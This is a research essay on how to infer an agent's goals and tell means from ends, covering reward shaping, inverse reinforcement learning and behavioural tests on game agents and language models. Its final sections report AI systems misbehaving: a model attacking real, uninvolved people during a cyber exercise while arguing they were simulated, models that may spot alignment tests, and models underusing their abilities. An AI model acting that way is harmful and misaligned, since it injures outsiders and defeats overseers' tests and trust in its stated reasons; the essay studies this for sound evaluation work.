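If researchers do not know what goal a system might have, they can choose some target variables and look for the utility function over them that best predicts its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without entering the cliff squares along the top row. Wind blows it an extra square upwards with probability 0.3. Goal squares are worth 10, cliff squares −10 and all others −1.

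One experiment made a growing share of a good policy's moves random. With 10% random moves, the policy scored 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility function found. With 50%, the scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9.

In the other experiment, the policy was always optimal but the goal region grew from one square to four:

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
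|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues explain that doing well on an easy task is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation, because more policies do well on it. This fits the fall from 37.8 to 16.8, though not the slight rise at the end. The scores in the last column stay high because an optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and so behaves as if only those squares were goals.

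With four goal squares, the measure gives a narrower goal a higher score than the reward for which the policy was optimal. The search for the best utility function can also miss it. With one goal square, the search found a utility function that scores 34.3, although the true reward scores 37.8. MacDermott and colleagues note that the search guarantees only a lower bound.

### When a means looks like an end

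MacDermott and colleagues also compare the scores for nearer and further outcomes. Suppose a cook's choice affects whether there is tea only by affecting whether there is boiling water. More exactly, suppose that once we know whether there is boiling water, learning whether there is tea gives no further information about what the cook chose. They prove that the cook's score for boiling water is then at least as high as the score for tea.

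The proof replaces the utility of the further outcome with an equivalent utility for the nearer one. If t is the further outcome and s the nearer one, the new utility is:

Utility of s = sum over t of P(t | s) × utility of t

Suppose tea is worth 10 to a cook, boiling water leads to tea nine times in ten, and there is no tea without boiling water. A cook who wanted boiling water for its own sake, and valued it at 9, would rank every policy the same way as a cook who wanted tea, so the two desires predict the same behaviour.

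MacDermott and colleagues call the nearer outcome a pseudo-terminal goal. They conclude that researchers need not look far ahead for evidence of goal-directedness, because an agent with a goal for next week will also appear to have one for tomorrow. This helps researchers find out whether a system is pursuing anything. But where the result applies, a distant end can never score higher than the means to it, even if the agent does not value the means for its own sake.

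The result does not apply to the mouse that sees where the cheese is and goes to that side. Its position is a means to getting the cheese, but the position it wants depends on where the cheese is. If the cheese is on each side equally often, a mouse that always gets it scores 0.69 for the cheese and 0 for any fixed preference about position. Behaviour in varied circumstances can therefore show that position was only a means.

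### Rewards that cancel out

Inverse reinforcement learning is a set of methods for inferring a system's rewards from its behaviour. But many different reward functions can produce the same behaviour, and some of them appear to reward a means as if it were an end.

A robot is in a room with a key and a locked door. Being outside is worth 10 to the robot, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. If it picks up the key at the first step and leaves at the second, its plan is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

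In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how a designer can add rewards for intermediate steps without changing which policies are best. This is called reward shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount for one step of delay, 0.9 in the example. If holding the key in the room has a potential of 4 and every other state has a potential of 0, the rewards become:

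| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | 0 | 0.9 × 4 − 0 = 3.6 |
| Stay in the room with the key | 0 | 0.9 × 4 − 4 = −0.4 |
| Leave with the key | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 4 = 6 |

The plan is now worth 3.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 9, as before. If the robot picked up the key and stayed forever, it would gain 3.6 and then lose 0.4 at every step. With discounting, these losses also add up to 3.6, so staying is still worth nothing.

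The same thing happens with any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The added rewards are:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next, which leaves only −Φ(s₀), provided that γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded. This amount depends on where the robot starts but not on what it does, so every policy's value changes equally and the best policy remains the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any addition without this form can change the best policy for some environment and some original reward.

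Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* helps interpret the 3.6 for picking up the key. An end is valuable in itself, but the value of a means depends on what happens later, so adding up the values of means and ends may count the same value twice. The 3.6 can be read as counting the value of being outside early, with the later deductions preventing it from being counted again.

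The cancellation doesn't depend on how the room works, so no change to the room would show which of the two reward functions the robot has. We can reasonably conclude that the two functions do not represent different ends. A robot that has to give back whatever it gains from the key does not value the key for its own sake in any way that affects its behaviour. If it could keep the 3.6, it would value the key for its own sake, but it might still behave the same way in this room.

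### The key and the door

Two robots can behave identically in the room but have different ends. The exit robot wants to be outside, while the key robot wants as many keys as possible and knows that there are more in the corridor. Both pick up the key, unlock the door and walk out. For the exit robot, the key is a means of getting outside. The key robot wants the key as an end, and goes outside as a means of getting more.

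Changing the room can let us tell the robots apart. Suppose that picking up a key takes a little effort and that both robots know about each change.

| Change | Exit robot | Key robot |
|---|---|---|
| A wall replaces the door | Ignores the key | Takes the key |
| The robot starts with a spare key | Ignores the key on the floor and leaves | Takes the key on the floor and leaves |
| A button also opens the door | Ignores the key and leaves | Takes the key and leaves |
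| The corridor has no keys | Takes the key and leaves | Takes the key and stays |

Removing the door breaks the link between the key and the exit, much as Kenton and colleagues broke the link between the mouse's position and the cheese. Providing the spare key guarantees the possible means, as in Ward and colleagues' test of intention. The button offers a substitute, which an agent should accept for a means but not for an end. Clearing the corridor tests whether leaving is itself a means.

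These tests still depend on what the robots believe. An exit robot might take a second key in case the first one broke, or ignore the button because it did not expect the button to work.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the same result when the rooms vary. If every room has a door, each robot always takes the key and always gets out. Both robots then score 0.69 for having a key and 0.69 for being outside. Suppose instead that half the rooms have a wall in place of the door, and the robot can see which kind of room it is in:

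| Robot | Score for having a key | Score for being outside |
|---|---|---|
| Exit robot | 0 | 0.35 |
| Key robot | 0.69 | 0.35 |

The exit robot takes the key in only half the rooms, so a desire for keys predicts its choices no better than chance. A desire to be outside scores 0.69 in rooms with a door, where it predicts what the robot does, and 0 in the others, where it makes no prediction, so its average score is 0.35. Each robot now scores highest for its actual end.

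### Care for other things

In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell suggest another way to recognise a means. Suppose someone wants only to bake a chocolate cake, and has everything except cocoa powder. While getting some, they will avoid breaking the eggs or damaging the oven, since they need both for the cake. Someone who wanted cocoa for its own sake, and nothing else, would not care about the eggs or the oven. Wentworth and Lorell argue that pursuing something as a means comes with implicit constraints against spoiling the other things the end requires.

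We could test the robots by leaving the key stuck in the lock so that pulling it out would jam the door. An exit robot would turn the key and leave it there, while a key robot might pull it out unless the keys in the corridor were worth more. But caution alone doesn't show that something is a means, because a person who liked both cocoa and eggs for their own sake would also be careful with the eggs. We would still have to find out whether they cared about the eggs once they could no longer make a cake.

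### Choosing the environments

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, 2016) studies how much an observer can learn about an agent's rewards by choosing the environments in which it acts. Behaviour in a single fixed environment does not determine the reward function. If the observer can make actions lead to any states with any probabilities, a small number of experiments can recover the rewards except for their scale and zero point. Behaviour cannot reveal these, because multiplying all the rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change the agent's choices.

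A simplified version shows why so few experiments are enough. Let the best state be worth 1 to the robot and the worst 0. We offer it a choice between a third state for certain and a gamble that leads to the best state with probability 0.5 and otherwise to the worst. If the robot takes the gamble, the third state is worth at most 0.5, and we can next offer a gamble with a 0.25 probability of the best state. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so ten choices narrow it to about a thousandth.

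This works for an agent that chooses perfectly and knows what each action leads to. Amin and Singh show that when researchers can use only a fixed set of environments, repeatedly picking the most informative one is close to the best strategy. But if none of those environments distinguishes wanting the key from wanting the exit, researchers still can't tell which one is the agent's end.

The opposite problem is to work out an agent's beliefs when we already know its goals. The theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* relies on many changes to the agent's environment. A later paper by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, *General agents contain world models* (2025), instead uses many goals in one environment. It proves that any agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that researchers can extract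 this model from the agent's policy.

The method resembles offering bets. Suppose an agent moves as intended on an icy floor with probability 0.75. We ask it to choose between two goals for its next 100 attempts: slip at most r times, or slip more than r times. A competent agent chooses the more likely goal, so as r increases, it switches from the second goal to the first at around r = 25. The switch shows that its policy contains an estimate of how slippery the floor is.

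Amin and Singh recover an agent's goals when its beliefs are known, and Richens and colleagues recover its beliefs when its goals are known. Neither result covers an unfamiliar robot whose beliefs and goals are both unknown. In that case, McGregor and colleagues find that many attributions of beliefs and goals fit the behaviour.

Even a good model of an agent's past behaviour may not predict what the agent will do somewhere new. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Alexis Bellot and colleagues assume that a model of the world guides an agent's behaviour, and derive bounds on what the agent might do in environments where nobody has observed it. Suppose a robot has always found the key under a lamp. Its past behaviour fits both having learned to look for lamps and having learned to look for keys. If someone moves the key away from the lamp, the robot might go to either,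 and more observations of rooms with the key under the lamp would not show which it will choose.

### Is goal-directedness objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern cases where MacDermott and colleagues' measure seems to give the wrong answer:

- **No cheese.** A mouse wanders around a grid that contains no cheese. All strategies are equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering is optimal and might count as pursuing it.
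- **A stone.** A stone replaces the mouse. It cannot move, so whatever it does is also optimal.
- **A black hole.** A black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

In each of these cases, every available policy has the same expected utility, so the most random policy with that utility chooses uniformly. The measure therefore predicts behaviour no better than a random guess, and the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this for the stone. They reply that 0 is also the highest possible score when there is no cheese, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. But a score of 0 means there is no evidence of a goal, which seems right for a mouse that cannot affect whether it gets cheese.

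They consider the black hole more doubtful, because the answer depends on how we formalise the case. If only falling in matters, the score is 0. If it matters how soon the mouse falls in, the mouse can affect its utility and may score more. These are different goals, so they should get different scores. The objection would be stronger against a definition that counted any optimal behaviour as goal-directed. The trivial attributions that McGregor and colleagues describe are of this kind, although they are offered as permissible interpretations, not measurements.

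Another objection is that when two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best choice depends on the other's, and the calculations grow rapidly with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem, but a quantity can be objective even if it is hard to compute. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by treating the second mouse's actual policy as a fixed part of the first mouse's environment. The score then describes the first mouse's behaviour against that particular rival.

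Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for it to be identified from their weights. But they tested only simple classifiers on raw weights, so other methods might succeed.

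The objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that goes for the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or to stop being hungry. Experimenters can offer another piece, delay the meal or feed the mouse first, and each test rules out some descriptions of its goal. But they can test only the alternatives they have thought of, and any description can be made more detailed. In CliffWorld, too, a goal of reaching the nearest squares fitted the policy better than the reward that covered all four.

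MacDermott and colleagues accept much of this. They describe the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that it will be misleadingly low if researchers leave out the variable that matters. The score can also be too high. If any utility function is allowed, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would therefore be uninformative.

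Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that the score describes how well a model fits a system. This fit is still objective, so two laboratories that study the same policy in the same environment, with the same variables and the same possible utility functions, should get the same score, apart from errors in the calculation. This is close to Dennett's own position that observers are free to choose a stance, but how well it predicts is an objective fact. We cannot determine a single answer about what a system wants from the score until someone has specified which outcomes to compare and in which environments.

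## What have these methods shown about the goals of AI systems?

Researchers have tried several of these tests on working AI systems, first on a game-playing agent and the language model GPT-4, then on language models that act in simulated worlds. In some tests, a system pursued something other than the goal its developers intended, or a means that no longer achieved anything. Other results are hard to interpret because a change to the prompt altered more than one thing.

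### The coin or the end of the level?

CoinRun is a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. By default, the player starts at the left end of the level and the coin is at the right end. In work published in 2022, Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin. The agent ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

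Ward and colleagues applied the guarantee test to this agent, checking whether it changed course once it was guaranteed to get the coin. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still headed for the end of the level, so the coin alone was not its reason for going there. A second agent, trained on levels with coins in many different places, no longer headed for the end when a coin was directly in front of it, which implies that it did intend to get the coin.

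In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the first agent's behaviour was consistent with either goal. The same was true of the robot that always found its key under a lamp.

Ward and colleagues concede that a full test, covering every minimal set of outcomes that includes the coin, is not feasible. An agent that wanted both the coin and the end of the level would also keep going when only the coin was certain, although it should have collected a coin so close. The test also does not show whether the first agent wanted to reach the end of the level or just to move right. Moving right always led to the end, so telling these goals apart would require a level that ends on the left.

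### An ambulance and a banana

Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4 by adding a fact to its prompt and comparing the replies. In one scenario, a user fears a heart attack and asks about chewing aspirin. In another, GPT-4 has been told to make the user say "banana", and the user asks what to have for breakfast.

| Scenario | First reply | Added fact | New reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Call for emergency help and don't self-treat | An ambulance is already on its way | Chew an aspirin, unless allergic |
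| Breakfast | Hints at a yellow fruit | The user suggests a banana | Agrees |
| Breakfast | Hints at a yellow fruit | The user suggests an apple | Approves, then hints at a yellow fruit again |

GPT-4 stopped urging the user to get help once help was certain, which is evidence that it intended the user to get help. It also stopped hinting once the user had said "banana". The apple case is a control which shows that GPT-4 was not simply reacting to the mention of a fruit. The ambulance case has no such control. If GPT-4 had also recommended aspirin after learning that a neighbour was on the way, its behaviour would need a different explanation.

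Another version tested whether GPT-4 would pursue a means to its goal. The instructions said that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked GPT-4 to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it first needed the user to say "monkey". After the user said it, GPT-4 tried to get them to say "banana".

The test went wrong when a user asked GPT-4 to translate instructions for making something dangerous. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Because guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, a naive reading of the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions to give the user that knowledge.

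Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the dangerous product, much as the driver in Chisholm's story did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle. Or GPT-4 may have understood the instructions from the start, and the explicit mention may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. They allow that, on the second explanation, GPT-4 may have intended to instruct the user after all.

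A third prompt could have included the product's name but nothing about what the user knew. If GPT-4 refused that request too, the name, rather than the guarantee, would explain the refusal. That result would fit both explanations, since both attribute the refusal to the name.

These are single conversations, offered as demonstrations. Ward and colleagues treat any difference in meaning between two replies as a change of policy, and they acknowledge that small details of the prompt can change a model's replies.

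### Unused ability

A system may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including the one by MacDermott and colleagues, mix the two together. They define goal-directedness as:

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance the system's abilities allow − random performance)

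Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks. Two blocks chosen at random have an average total height of 15 cm. The model measures blocks well enough to build towers that average 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 0.67. A model that measured badly but built towers as tall as its measurements allowed would score 1, even if its towers were shorter.

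To find out what a model's abilities allow it to do, the researchers test each ability separately and simulate the result of combining them. In one task, the model has to find the tallest tower from noisy measurements that it can repeat as often as it likes. In another, it knows the heights of the blocks and has to divide them into two towers that are as equal as possible. In a third, it also has to build the towers, while one action in five is replaced by a random one and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it. The fourth task combines all of these.

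Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each combination of task and number of blocks 30 times. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall somewhat short on tasks that involved measuring. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model.

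Estimating a block's height was the whole task in one test and only a means to another goal in the others. Every model took fewer measurements in those other tests. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still worse than its abilities allowed.

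Everitt and colleagues measure only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt, so a low score does not show what the model was doing instead. They point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, and skipping measurements would serve those goals. Researchers could test this by giving the model a single command that returns ten measurements at once. If the model had been skipping measurements to save words, it should use the command and build better towers.

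The method also assumes that the model knows how to combine the smaller tasks, which the logs mostly support, and that the smaller tasks need less motivation than the full task. All eight models are far behind current ones, so their scores are weak evidence about today's systems, but researchers can apply the same definition to newer models.

### A key with no door

A robot whose goal is to leave a room should ignore a key once a wall has replaced the door. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. The model received a grid of walls and open squares as text, and chose one move at a time to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible.

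Without keys, the model did worse as grids got larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model's moves therefore seemed to depend on the task and not on a preference for one side of the grid. The researchers then added keys:

| Grid | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
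| A key but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two equally short paths, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths without a key | 75.5% | Not applicable |

When the key was necessary, 98.7% of the model's moves were optimal. When there was no door, 97.2% were optimal, and 75% of the few non-optimal moves went towards the key, though some would have done so by chance. For the grid with two paths, Arghal and colleagues do not report how often the model took the same path when there was no key, so the key may not account for all of its preference for that path.

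Even so, the model sometimes pursued a key, a familiar means, when it served no purpose. This does not show that the key had become an end, because a model that valued keys as much as the goal should have picked up nearly all of them. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions did not always override this association.

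The model may also have misunderstood the task. All the grids with keys used the same prompt, which explained how keys open doors and included an example with both. A model that misread the prompt could have believed that it needed the key, and so mistakenly treated the key as a means to its goal.

Two further changes to the prompt would help separate these explanations. If the prompt stated that the key was useless, a model that had only misunderstood should ignore it. If the prompt called the key "object X" but kept the same rules, an association with games should have much less effect. If a model still went out of its way for the object after both changes, that would be stronger evidence that it valued the object for its own sake.

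### A map inside the network

A wrong move may reflect either a different goal or a mistaken belief, so Arghal and colleagues also looked for the model's beliefs in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict what is in each square from these numbers.

The best probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it located walls poorly. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the map decoded by the probe. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 57.9% on average were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

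This is suggestive, but the decoded map did not predict the model's moves better than the real grid did. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of moves were optimal in the real grid and 90.1% on the decoded map. On the largest, the figures were 78.7% and 78.5%. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal improved the fit, but it also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

Other probes were used to look for plans. A probe could predict the model's next move 41.5% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% of the time afterward, compared with 25% for a random guess. It predicted the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time before the reasoning, compared with 0.1% for guessing, but did worse afterward. The reasoning therefore seems to make the next move clearer, but the longer plan and the map less clear.

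A probe can find information that the network never uses. To check whether the model used what their probes found, Arghal and colleagues ran it on pairs of grids that called for different moves, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying the activations of a single layer changed none of the 456 moves tested, but copying those of all the layers always changed the move. The activations therefore contain the information that guides the model's choice, but the researchers have not shown that the model uses the particular map or plan that their probes found.

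Arghal and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models plan ahead, including work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025). In these studies, models selected later parts of their output before writing the words that led up to them. They also cite Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) and Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) for similar findings in other kinds of network. Bush and colleagues studied a network trained with model-free reinforcement learning, so planning can emerge even when the designers do not build in a model of the world. This makes it more reasonable to speak of such a system's beliefs about what its actions will do. However, evidence that a system has a plan does not show which step is its end and which steps are only means.

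### Replaying an attack

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to attack a software maintainer unconnected with the exercise. AISI (2026) reports that nobody was harmed.

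The model had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was really why it attacked. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added details that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. They used random combinations of up to 16 of these additions, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of each one.

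From each edited summary, the researchers either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. With about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

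If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed the maintainer was simulated, the added facts should have stopped it. So its decision probably did not depend on its stated reason. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They found 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the maintainer had a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant could have the same file.

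The model may instead have accepted the facts when it answered questions but not while it was working. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's training to avoid harm may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They don't have enough information about the training to check this.

### Which fact to change

The replays dealt with whether the target was real. A diagram of means and ends suggests a second change, which is to put the flag in the summary as if the model had already found it. Together, the two changes would separate three explanations:

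| Explanation | Target is clearly real | Flag is already found |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the flag, but would not knowingly harm real people | Stops | Stops |
| Wants the flag, even at the expense of real people | Continues | Stops |
| Wants to attack for its own sake | Continues | Continues |

The results count against the first explanation, at least if the model believed the added facts while it was working, but they do not decide between the other two. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 was probably trying to complete its task, but say this is difficult to analyse. The second explanation also needs some refinement, because an explicit prohibition usually stopped the model even though 16 facts about the target had not.

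As with the two smokers, the causal graph is the same under all three explanations, and the predictions in the table depend on which outcome is marked as the end. The researchers could have thought of the same experiment without a diagram. Drawing one is useful mainly because they have to state, before seeing the results, which explanations each result would count against.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 simulated exercises with eight models. Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. Opus 5.5 usually held back on the grounds that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 usually cited practical obstacles. If these reasons are genuine, removing the obstacles should lead GPT-5.5 to attack and make no difference to Opus 5.5.

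### Models that suspect a test

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also affect its decision, and changing the scenario may increase that suspicion. In the 100 exercises, Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that someone might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Newer Anthropic models considered this much more often and attacked much less, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising such tests.

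GPT-6 Astra's attacks, by contrast, may overstate what it would do to a real target, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. The researchers therefore left it out of the replays. Of the seven models they did replay, all except Opus 5.5 often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This finding depends partly on the question, since the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

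Researchers also have to know which variables to change. In the AISI case, they got the idea from what Mythos 5 had written about its targets. But in many of the runs where models attacked, they wrote nothing about harm to real people, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. The experiment with the key was easier to design because the researchers had placed the key themselves.

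### Does a frozen model have reasons?

The parameters of these language models stayed fixed during the tests. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 can still count as an adaptive agent, because it responds appropriately to new facts in its prompt over a wide range of tasks. They conclude that it roughly meets the condition for inferring intention from behaviour, which is that the agent chooses the best policy whatever the experimenters change.

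Later results make this harder to accept for language models in general. The models that Everitt and colleagues tested did not use all their abilities, and GPT-OSS-20B made detours for a useless key. Mythos 5 gave one answer about the maintainer when asked and acted on another while working, so it is unclear which an observer should treat as its belief. For such systems, a change in behaviour is evidence of a reason, but unchanged behaviour may only mean that the model failed to take the new fact into account.

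Kenton and colleagues hold that the agent may be the training process rather than the frozen model. The CoinRun experiments covered both. Moving the coin showed what an existing agent would do, and training another agent with coins in varied places showed how an agent's goal depended on its training. Only the first kind of evidence is available for Mythos 5. This kind is more useful for predicting what a deployed model will do, since users change its prompts but not its training.
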